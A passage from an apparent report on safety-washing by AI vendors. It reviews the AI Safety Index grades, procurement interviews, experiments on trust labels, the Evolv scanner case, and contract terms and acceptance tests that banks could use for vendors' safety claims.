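The analyst should then compare each vendor with others of the same kind, as Lublóy and colleagues recommend for industries, and publish the scores for talk and action separately. Subtracting one from the other would repeat the problem with Yu's formula, which can give a silent, careless company the same score as a talkative, average one. Finally, the analyst should check whether vendors with high action scores later had fewer serious failures, because until someone does, we can't say that the score measures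 safety effort.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest existing thing to a comparison of companies' safety efforts. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition grades nine model developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

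Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the six area scores. The table also gives scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025).

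| Company | Summer 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

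The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C fits the published scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3.

Small differences in the scores mean very little. If four reviewers graded an area and one of them raised a company's grade from D to D+, the overall score would rise by about 0.0125, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It has also added indicators and a reviewer since 2025, so Anthropic's rise from 2.64 to 2.66 is uninformative.

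A bigger limitation of the Index as a measure of safety-washing is that it grades what companies do and publish without comparing this with what they claim. A company could get an F like Mistral's whether it overstates its safety or hardly mentions it. The reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI, which is a different fault from exaggerating the company's safety.

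The Index also scores what companies say along with what they do. Companies can earn credit for signing voluntary codes, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. A company might reasonably reject such a prohibition and still test its products well. The institute also says that it cannot verify companies' claims independently and "must assume official reports are truthful", an assumption that a measure of safety-washing has to question.

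Some of the written findings are more useful than the grades. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. An analyst could count the promises that companies withdraw and check whether their marketing still relies on them. According to the report, reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI also diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is close to an accusation of decoupling, but the report doesn't score it. One reviewer used the term "safety-washing" in objecting to companies that present their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

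Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported this reply, and also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral's objection is fair for products that customers finish themselves, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, which a company can write however it releases its models. The reviewers' views are a reason to read their explanations as well as the grades, particularly on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

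A bank choosing an assistant can use the Index as background at most. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### How common safety-washing is among enterprise AI sellers

No published study appears to have measured safety-washing across many companies. The closest estimates concern AI washing by listed companies. Wen and Guo labelled 12.4% of Chinese company-quarters as AI washing, and they cite other Chinese studies that found 12% to 15%. They also credit Li with a figure of about 10.8% for the United States, but they misdescribe Li's method, so it would be wise to trace that figure to its source before repeating it.

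The similarity of these percentages is weak evidence that roughly one company in eight is AI washing, because each percentage depends on the researchers' thresholds for too much talk and too little investment. Wen and Guo would have found fewer candidates if they had looked in the top tenth for talk instead of the top quarter.

Elsayed identifies the lack of standard definitions and measures as a major barrier to research on AI washing. Safety-washing has the same problem, and the nine codes are only one possible solution. But the study of 264 vendors' policies on security flaws shows that researchers can assemble a sample of AI sellers. If an analyst coded one randomly chosen safety claim from each of 264 randomly chosen vendors and found that a fifth were safety-washing, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 25%. The estimate would cover only public claims, unless buyers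 agreed to share the sales decks and questionnaire answers they had received.

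## How buyers judge claims about AI safety

Buyers may ignore misleading claims, so counting the claims doesn't show how much damage they do. The closest evidence about professional buyers comes from interviews in which American government staff described what they ask vendors and how they judge the answers. Experiments can measure the effect of a claim more precisely, but the ones described here tested members of the public.

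### What public buyers do with vendors' answers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors about a product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies about the form. Two researchers also scored 39 completed forms for how much they disclosed.

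Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for this. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. Another answered the performance question with the time its product saved in writing reports, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports were right.

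One buyer, a city finance specialist, told the researchers they had no interest in the programming, only in "how does it solve the problem?" Others wanted evidence about training data and bias but couldn't get it from the forms. Agencies often used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's practices. So at least some buyers use evidence about data security and management when they lack evidence about the AI itself, although interviews can't show how much a certificate improves a vendor's chances.

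A vendor may give an empty answer for reasons other than poor testing. Vendors feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws, and those who had built on another company's model often couldn't see how that company had trained it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the question as a "gotcha".

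A vendor's figures don't help buyers who can't interpret them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but didn't know whether the reported figure was good. A team in another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Several employees wanted an outside body to vet products for them.

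These are small samples, and the second leans towards large cities. A big bank probably has more staff who can read a test report than a city does. But *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) gives a reason to expect the same problem wherever buyers lack experts. Without them, an assessment may depend on whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than satisfactory, in which case a well-written but unsupported claim would pass.

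### Experiments with AI labels

Labels are the best-studied kind of safety assurance. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and sex. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (such as recommending music), and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label, and rated the same uses again as if the AI had earned it.

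| Rating | Average before the label | Average rise with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

The researchers report standardised effects (Hedges' g) of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures divide the average change in rating by how much the change varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of people's original ratings instead reduces the largest effect to about 0.3 (9.12 ÷ 30.76). Some of that effect may also come from the study design, because everyone rated the same AI twice, with a description of a label in between, and could easily have guessed which way the second rating was supposed to go.

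The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here includes keeping the service running, and several of the 12 interviewees pointed out that the label didn't tell them how often the AI was right. Some worried about "blind trust". Yet survey respondents placed more trust in an AI that diagnoses illness or approves loans when it had the label. These results suggest that many people would believe a vendor that passed off good data handling as evidence of accurate answers.

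De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the before-and-after problem in *Beyond Black Boxes* by showing different people different versions. In their first experiment, 128 people, recruited mostly through social media and personal messages, imagined applying for a job through an AI system. A "trustworthy AI" label raised intention to use such a system by 1.10 points on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.21 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.46.

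The longer label also increased people's belief that the system was competent by 0.55 points over the plain label. It named the principles but gave no test results or other evidence about MyJob. A vendor could produce the same effect by adding a list of values to its slide.

The third experiment is the most reliable because its 846 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. The longer label raised intention to use the system by an estimated 0.55 points, roughly a quarter of its effect in the second experiment. The researchers had told the comparison group that the system had no label, which should have made the difference bigger, if anything. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they found no clear sign that labels matter more when the stakes are high. They also found that seeing a labelled system made people less confident in the competence of an unlabelled one. In a tender,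 this could hurt a careful vendor that hasn't paid for a certificate.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a label that could also give a product a poor rating. In the study, 100 adults in Germany and Austria rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness and some with no label. They rated the unlabelled products about the same as the yellow ones. An earlier study by Pfeuffer, with labels for data security and privacy only, had the same result. A vendor whose product deserves a red light is therefore better off showing no label, and buyers who treat a missing label as average help to create the lemons market that Akerlof described.

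Pfeuffer also added advertising slogans to some of the products, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. This gives a little hope that phrases like "safe by design" don't raise buyers' trust either, but the slogans weren't about safety. Pfeuffer also suspects that a claim with a statistic in it might work better, which would apply to safety claims like "Blocks 99% of attacks".

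A single phrase can matter in other settings. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports experiments in which people saw descriptions of products such as televisions that were identical except that one version included the words "artificial intelligence". That version made people less inclined to buy, apparently because it lowered their emotional trust. A vendor that can't hide the AI in its product therefore has a reason to describe it in reassuring terms.

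In all the label experiments, the researchers told participants that a system had earned its label. Relying on a label may be sensible if a competent auditor awarded it, so higher ratings don't prove that anyone was fooled. Amtivo comes closer to testing whether people are fooled. It showed people in Britain ten real trust marks and three it had invented, including one for a nonexistent "Residential Electrical Safety Authority", and reports that one in three were fooled by the fakes. Its figure deserves less weight than the academic results because Amtivo sells certification and benefits if people worry about fake marks.

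A purchasing committee should be harder to fool than these participants because it has weeks instead of minutes, can include a security specialist, and can ask to see the report behind a label. But the city employees had those advantages too, and some still couldn't tell a good figure from a bad one. Committees do seem to share the habit of relying on a certificate when the product itself is hard to judge, since Kuehnert and colleagues heard about it from agencies. The effects are probably not the same size, though, so a rise of 9 points out of 100 in a Swiss survey is no basis for predicting how a bank will score a bid.

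### Vague and false green claims

Greenwashing researchers have tested whether people notice misleading claims, which the AI label studies did not do. Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer (2018), in *Misleading consumers with green advertising?*, ran experiments with 486 people in the United States and 300 in Germany. The experiments compared honest environmental claims with vague and false ones, and some of the advertisements included pleasant pictures of nature. People tended to recognise the false claims as greenwashing and to think worse of the brand, but they did not notice anything wrong with the vague claims. The pictures, which contained no information, made misleading advertisements more appealing.

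The result for vague claims probably also applies to AI. Words like "trustworthy" and "responsible" give readers no reason to object, and a committee with 200 pages to read has little time to ask what each adjective means. A shield or padlock icon might have the same effect as the forest picture, but that is a guess.

The result for false claims is less likely to carry over. People can spot a false claim only if they know something that contradicts it, and many shoppers know a little about plastic and petrol. Almost nobody outside the vendor knows whether an assistant makes 1 severe error per 100,000 answers or 20. A committee may therefore be no better at spotting a false number than the participants were at spotting a vague phrase, and may even find the number more convincing.

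*Making Green Stuff?* (2018) reports that greenwashing slightly improved how people rated a company's environmental performance, badly damaged their view of its integrity, and did not increase their interest in buying. These results may not deter AI vendors from making misleading safety claims, because the damage to integrity presumably depends on people realising that a claim is misleading, and a software buyer may never find out.

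### From trust to purchase

None of these experiments recorded a real purchase, and they measured several different things that are easy to run together.

| Source | What people reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Trust and willingness to use | Both rose with a label |
| De Almeida and colleagues | Trust and intention to use | Both rose with a label |
| Pfeuffer | Trust, intention to use and the extra they would pay | All rose from red to green |
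| Washington State University | Intention to buy | Fell when the description mentioned AI |
| *Making Green Stuff?* | Interest in buying | No gain from greenwashing |

The figures on price are the weakest. Pfeuffer asked people how much more they would pay for the product with the better light. The question assumed that they would pay more, and they did not have to spend any money when they answered.

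An organisation can buy an AI product even when the staff who review it don't trust the vendor's claims. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* describes an IT director who asked a vendor about its model's performance, was told that the information was "proprietary", and refused to buy. She could refuse because her city had made AI review compulsory. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many products that failed to meet the city's standards were bought even though the reviewers had not been deceived. A survey of those reviewers' trust in the vendor would have poorly predicted what their city bought.

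### Why Evolv's customers stayed

The Evolv case is a rare example of how real buyers responded after an authority challenged a safety claim. Under its 2024 settlement with the FTC, the company had to let some schools cancel their contracts for its weapons scanners. Evolv (2025) reported on 31 March that 65 customers had been eligible and 60, or 92%, had kept their contracts. The five that asked to cancel had 24 scanners in total, and four of the 65 had bought a total of ten more scanners since the settlement.

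These are the company's own figures, but it reported them to investors, who can sue over false statements. The group is also a fairly tough test, because the schools the order excluded, such as those that had run a pilot first, were probably among the happiest customers.

The simplest explanation is that the schools liked the scanners. Hunterbrook, whose affiliated investment fund held Evolv shares at the time, interviewed several school security directors in late 2024. One, in Madera, California, had sent police officers through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied, although he knew that small knives could get through on the less sensitive settings. Rio Rancho schools in New Mexico ran their own accuracy tests. The director in Niagara Falls called the scanners a "huge deterrent". It isn't clear how many of these districts had the right to cancel, but Wyoming Valley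 West in Pennsylvania did, and it increased its number of scanners by half.

A school's own test is much better evidence than a brochure, but it is still small. If officers carried 20 weapons through and the scanner caught all 20, it could be missing up to 14% of such weapons at the usual 95% confidence. Schools learn even less about misses from daily operation, because they rarely find out that a knife got through unless somebody uses it. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months, and 123 were weapons. That is about 272 alerts for every weapon found. Staff complained about the false alarms but couldn't tell how many weapons the scanners had missed.

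Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. In Prince William County, Virginia, the scanners found no guns in their first school year, and the count of other weapons dropped by 72%. The district believes students stopped bringing weapons, but the scanners may have missed some. Evolv has encouraged customers to test its products and talk to other users, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Testing is good advice, but talking to other users helps less than it seems to, because they don't know what their scanners missed either.

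Switching costs also mattered. All five customers that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. A school that gave up its scanners in February would have needed a replacement, the money to pay for it and new training for its guards. The digital rights group EFF noted that one Kentucky district had spent $17 million on the system. But switching costs don't explain why four customers bought more.

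Some officials may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, particularly if they had recommended the scanners to worried parents. The interviews can't show whether this happened, because an official defending an old decision would say much the same as a satisfied one. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* does show that opinions differed, with some Utah schools reporting problems with the scanners and others valuing them as a deterrent.

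The last possibility is that the safety claims never persuaded anyone and mainly gave officials something to cite for a decision they had already made. Dorchester County wrote in an email that "Doing nothing was NOT an option". Such a district needs to show parents that it has acted, and a scanner at the door does that whether or not it catches every knife. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating Evolv's marketing. That fits this explanation, but the district may also have looked at the scanners, known that an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and wanted them anyway.

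Satisfaction and switching costs have the most direct support as explanations for why schools didn't cancel. But the satisfaction was largely with things the schools could see, such as short queues and confiscated weapons, and the FTC's complaint was partly about things they couldn't see. The schools' decisions about cancelling also don't show whether the original claims influenced the purchase, because two years later the schools had their own experience to go on.

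Evolv's business still grew after the case. Quartr's *Evolv Technologies (EVLV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives revenue of $145.9 million for 2025, up 40% from 2024. That figure includes stadiums and hospitals as well as schools, and the new customers bought after the order restricted what Evolv could claim, so their purchases are weak evidence that buyers don't care about misleading claims.

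### An experiment with procurement staff

None of the studies above randomly varied a safety claim in bids that professional buyers then scored. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit people who evaluate software bids for banks, insurers and public bodies. They might find some of them through the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 member organisations.

Each participant would score four bids to supply an assistant that explains loan terms. The bids would come from four invented vendors with similar prices and features, and each bid would contain a different version of the safety claim.

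| Version | Wording | Proof attached |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Safe by design" | None |
| B | "Blocks 99% of attacks" | None |
| C | "Blocks 99% of attacks" | A SOC 2 report |
| D | "Blocks 99% of attacks" | A dated report on 800 attacks against the version on sale, listing the 8 that succeeded |

The versions would rotate among the vendors, so that a quarter of participants saw each vendor with each claim. Otherwise a vendor's popularity could make its claim look more persuasive.

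The main outcome would be a score from 1 to 15 for how well the assistant resists attempts to make it break its rules. One of the cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* uses that scale, with about ten evaluators, and invites the three best bidders to give a demonstration. Participants would score resistance to attack rather than the whole bid, because a SOC 2 report can fairly earn a vendor points for data security. They would also choose two vendors to invite and list any documents they wanted to see first, because those choices are closer to real behaviour than a score is.

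Each step down the table changes one thing. If B scores higher than A, a bare number impresses buyers more than a slogan. If C scores higher than B, buyers are giving credit for evidence about something else, which is how vendors would profit from substituted meaning. If D scores no higher than C, vendors have little commercial reason to run the right test.

The number of participants needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ δ²

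Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. One point seems reasonable, since it could decide who reaches the final three. The standard deviation of the scores, σ, might be 3 points, which makes δ a third of a standard deviation, close to the effect on trust in the Swiss survey. The correlation between two scores from the same person, ρ, might be 0.5, because some people are generous markers and others are harsh. With three comparisons and a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 2.39. For an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference, z₂ is 0.84. The result is

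n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × 2 × 9 × 0.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 94

Rounding up to 96 gives 24 people for each of the four arrangements, and recruiting 108 would allow for a tenth of them dropping out. The values of σ and ρ are guesses that a pilot should check. If ρ were only 0.2, the experiment would need about 151 people.

If D and C scored the same, the researchers should report the confidence interval as well as the finding of "no difference". With 96 people, the interval would extend about 0.6 points either way, which would rule out a one-point increase for proper evidence but not an increase of half a point.

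The biggest weakness is that people who see four safety claims in a row may work out what the experiment is about and read the proof more carefully than they would at work. Putting the claim on an inside page of a long bid would make this less likely. Showing each person only one bid would avoid the problem, but it would take about 190 people per version, or 760 in all, and procurement staff are hard to recruit.

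The participants would also score alone, with no money at stake. Researchers could then have them discuss the bids in groups and score again, as real committees do, to see whether one sceptical member changes the others' minds. Testing a real purchase is harder, since nobody should plant a misleading claim in a live tender. But a bank could randomly give half of its evaluators a one-page note on what each vendor's evidence covers, and compare their scores with the other half's. All the bidders would get the same treatment, because each evaluator would have notes on every bid or on none.

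## Turning claims into procurement questions and contract terms

A bank can test the fictional vendor's assistant carefully, choose it because of the results, and then sign a contract that promises none of them. It can avoid this by taking six steps in order:

1. List the claims that the purchase relies on.
2. Ask for the evidence behind each one.
3. Score the answers, giving more weight to proof than to wording.
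4. Run an acceptance test on the version the bank will use.
5. Write the claims that survive into the contract.
6. Repeat the test when the model changes.

The bank should send its evidence requests and draft contract terms together, at the start. Once the bank has announced a winner, that vendor knows the bank would have to reopen the tender to get better terms.

### Asking for evidence

The bank relies on a claim when it would act differently if the claim were false. If the bank plans to let the assistant answer customers without a human check, it relies on the claimed error rate. It might not rely on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate unless its own rules require one.

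Each request should name the document the bank wants, because a general request like "Describe your approach to security" invites an essay. For the 99% claim, the bank could write: "Attach the test report. State the version, who ran the test, how many attacks they tried, in which languages, and how many succeeded. If there is no report, write 'none'." The last sentence makes it easy for the vendor to admit that it has no report.

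A vendor that builds on another company's model should also list what it has added, because without that list a bank can't tell which of the developer's test results still apply. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), suggests that US federal agencies ask vendors that did not develop the model about their filters, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and fine-tuning.

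### Scoring two bids

Suppose the fictional vendor, bidder A, competes with a plainer rival, bidder B. Evaluators give each answer up to 5 points for wording, meaning how clearly and fully it responds, and up to 5 for proof:

- 0: no evidence
- 1: evidence the vendor describes but won't show
- 2: evidence about another product, version or kind of safety
- 3: the vendor's dated test or check of the version on sale
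- 4: a test the bank could repeat, or a certificate it has confirmed with the issuer
- 5: a similar result from the bank or an independent tester

| Claim | A: wording | A: proof | B: wording | B: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Resistance to attack | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Certificate | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Legal compliance | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
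| Total out of 25 | 24 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Percentage | 96% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

Bidder A lost points for proof because its attack test was on the underlying model, its certificate covers another product, and it would show only a slide about its error rate. If wording counts for 70% of the score and proof for 30%, A wins:

A = 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 20 = 73.2

B = 0.7 × 52 + 0.3 × 68 = 56.8

Swapping the weights reverses the ranking:

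A = 0.3 × 96 + 0.7 × 20 = 42.8

B = 0.3 × 52 + 0.7 × 68 = 63.2

The two bids tie when proof carries about 48% of the weight. Equal weights would therefore give B a lead of only 2 points, which one generous evaluator could overturn. A minimum score is safer than a weight alone. If the bank requires a proof score of at least 3 on every claim it relies on, A has to produce better evidence or drop out.

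The proof score measures how well a vendor has supported its claim, not how safe its product is. Bidder B might have excellent evidence that its product blocks only 90% of attacks. The bank therefore needs to decide separately whether the proven performance is good enough for the job.

### The acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial the product must pass before the buyer has to pay in full. The bank should set the pass marks before it sees any results, and test the assistant with the settings and tools its customers will use.

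The US government's general rules for buying AI are a good model. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to test proposed systems before award "to the greatest extent practicable". Independent evaluations during the contract must use data that the agency has defined itself, that resembles real use and that the vendor should not be able to see. If the vendor runs the tests, its results should, where practicable, be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

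To test the claim about attacks, the bank could try 500 distinct attacks and accept the assistant if no more than 9 succeed. A 1% rate would produce 5 successes on average, but the limit is higher because chance can raise the count even when the vendor's claim is true. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% about 7%. The bank should also ask 500 ordinary questions and count the refusals. Reviewing all 1,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

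A trial of this size cannot confirm an error rate of 1 in 100,000, so the bank needs a contract term that shifts some of the cost of errors to the vendor.

### Why a sales claim may bind nobody

Vendors' standard contracts often contain four kinds of clause that can leave a marketing claim without legal force.

An entire agreement clause states that the written contract replaces everything the parties said before, so if "blocks 99% of attacks" appears on the website but not in the contract, the vendor hasn't promised it. Some contracts add a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer confirms that it did not rely on earlier statements. If a bank chose the vendor because of the 99% figure, it would be confirming something untrue by signing that clause.

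These clauses do not always protect a supplier that lied to win the contract. In *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), an English court found that a software supplier had won a contract partly by falsely saying it had properly analysed how long the project would take. The entire agreement clause did not exclude liability for misrepresentation, and a £30 million liability cap did not apply because the supplier's salesman had lied. The supplier later settled for £318 million. But buyers rarely find such clear evidence of dishonesty, and the case took years. Courts in Delaware, whose law many American contracts use, often enforce a clear non-reliance clause between businesses even when the buyer alleges fraud.

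"As is" terms remove promises about quality that the law might otherwise add to a sale. In November 2025, Anthropic claimed on its launch page that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. Its commercial terms that year provided its services and their outputs "as is", with no warranty that the outputs were accurate. The claim and the terms are compatible, since a model can be the best available and still come without a guarantee, but the terms would have offered little help to a customer whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction.

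OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 gave customers slightly more. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise that August, promising "enterprise-grade security and privacy". The terms warranted that the services would materially match their documentation, but disclaimed other warranties. A customer with terms like these should ask the vendor to put its test results in the documentation. Both companies revise their terms, so a buyer should check the version that applies to its own order.

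The same OpenAI terms generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a bank pays $100,000 a year under such a cap, and its assistant quotes the wrong interest rate to 4,000 customers, costing the bank $200 per customer. The bank loses $800,000 and can recover at most $100,000. The US government also accepts some caps. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, issued an AI clause that caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

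The last clause lets the vendor change the service. If the vendor can replace the model whenever it likes, the assistant a bank uses in May could be different from the one it tested in March, even if the acceptance test was perfect.

A buyer can override all four clauses by attaching its own schedule of safety terms and stating that the schedule prevails. GSA's clause, for example, takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including "click-wrap" terms that users accept by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

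### The five claims as contract terms

The next table turns the fictional vendor's sentence into terms a bank could propose. A lawyer would need to adapt them, and the numbers are examples. "Current version" means version 4.2 with the bank's settings, then any version that replaces it.

| Claim | Measure | Test conditions | Version | Reporting duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe by design | The assistant cannot change customer records | The bank's engineers inspect its permissions and attempt 50 changes | Current version | 30 days' notice before adding any tool that can act on accounts | The bank can refuse the tool or leave without a fee |
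| Blocks 99% of attacks | At most 9 successes in 500 attacks and 15 refusals in 500 ordinary questions | Attacks the vendor has not seen, in English and Spanish, through the bank's own login | Current version, with a retest after each change of model | Notice of any newly discovered working attack within 72 hours | 30 days to fix it, then 20% off the fee until a retest succeeds |
| Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers | A severe error is a wrong rate, fee or deadline given to a customer | 200 real answers a month, chosen at random, plus all complaints | Whatever version gave the answer | Notice within 7 days of severe errors that other customers find | $50,000 per confirmed error, and a right to leave after two in 12 months |
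| ISO/IEC 42001 certified | The vendor holds a valid certificate that covers the assistant's development | The bank confirms the certificate and its scope with the issuer | The attached certificate and its renewals | Notice of suspension, expiry or a narrower scope within 5 working days | 90 days to restore it, then a right to leave |
| Complies with the EU AI Act | The assistant meets each of the vendor's duties on an attached list | Explaining loan terms to customers in named countries, with evidence for each duty | Current version | An updated list when the law or the assistant changes | Correction at the vendor's expense, and compensation for losses the breach causes |

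The first row is much narrower than "safe by design", and the vendor may resist it for that reason. If it does, the bank has learned that the slogan did not cover even this narrower claim.

The right to leave after two severe errors should rarely affect an honest vendor. With 20,000 answers a year and a true rate of 1 severe error per 100,000, the bank would expect 0.2 severe errors a year and have about a 2% chance of two or more. With a true rate of 7.5 per 100,000, the chance would be about 44%, but it would drop to about 17% if the bank noticed only half the errors. The term therefore works much better for a bank that logs complaints carefully.

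American courts may refuse to enforce the fixed $50,000 payment if it isn't a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss, so the bank should record how it arrived at the figure. The contract must also specify whether these payments count towards the liability cap, because if they do, two errors would use up a $100,000 cap.

### Retesting when the model changes

The sixth step needs time as well as a contractual right. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause. Under that clause, before replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions). Zava notes that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee this trial period.

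The contractor must also give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the safeguards or makes the answers less truthful. This is useful for unintended changes. A bank should ask for advance notice of planned changes, because its assistant could give hundreds of answers in the seven days after a change.

Application vendors have less control over the timetable. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November, 61 days later. When another company controls the retirement, GSA's clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on the notice. A customer told on the last permitted day, 7 October, would have had 54 days left. A 30-day trial would then have left 24 days to fix problems or move to another product. A vendor can't promise to go back to a model that its developer has switched off, so the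 bank also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as sending questions to staff.

To avoid wasteful retesting after small changes, the bank could run the full acceptance test for a new model and only 100 fixed cases after a change to filters or instructions. If the results on those cases get noticeably worse, it could then run the full test.

### Official templates in December 2026

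Government buyers have written several templates that a bank can borrow from. They differ mainly in how much they let the seller grade itself.

| Template | Status | What it asks for as proof | What it accepts on the seller's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| US buying rules, April 2025 | Bind most federal agencies | Tests before award where practicable, and a right to keep testing | Vendor-run tests, if the agency monitors them closely |
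| US memorandum on "unbiased AI", December 2025 | Lapses in December 2027 unless extended | A usage policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a feedback channel; test results are optional | The developer's own summaries and scores |
| GSA's AI clause | Effective since 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking | Access for the government's own automated tests | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy |
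| EU model clauses for high-risk AI, 2025 | Voluntary | Tests against thresholds set beforehand, and documents an outsider could assess | The supplier's own assessment that it conforms |
| UK procurement note PPN 017, February 2025 | For central government | Proportionate checks on bidders | Answers about how suppliers use AI |
| GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet | Voluntary form for US state and local governments | Written answers to 23 questions | Nearly everything |

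Of the two American memoranda, the April one addresses whether a system performs well in its intended use, while the December one implements an executive order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A vendor can meet the December memorandum's minimum requirements with four documents and no test of the finished product. But the memorandum tells agencies to make its requirements material to payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has since made that memorandum mandatory policy for its own purchases.

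GSA's clause has the strongest testing terms of the American texts. It lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must make best efforts to provide tools for testing the system as the agency has configured it, because that is the version that matters to users.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain the best idea for dealing with marketing, which is to define a system's "intended purpose" partly by the supplier's "promotional or sales materials and statements". The supplier must then manage risks and test the system in light of that purpose. A vendor that advertised its assistant for loan advice would find it hard to defend having tested it only for drafting emails. Not every advertised claim becomes binding, however. The 99% figure would bind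 the vendor only if the parties wrote it into the annex on accuracy or the one on security.

On request, the supplier must also test the system in the buyer's environment. But the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out its own conformity assessment, which it must repeat after a substantial modification. A cautious buyer should add a right to do its own testing.

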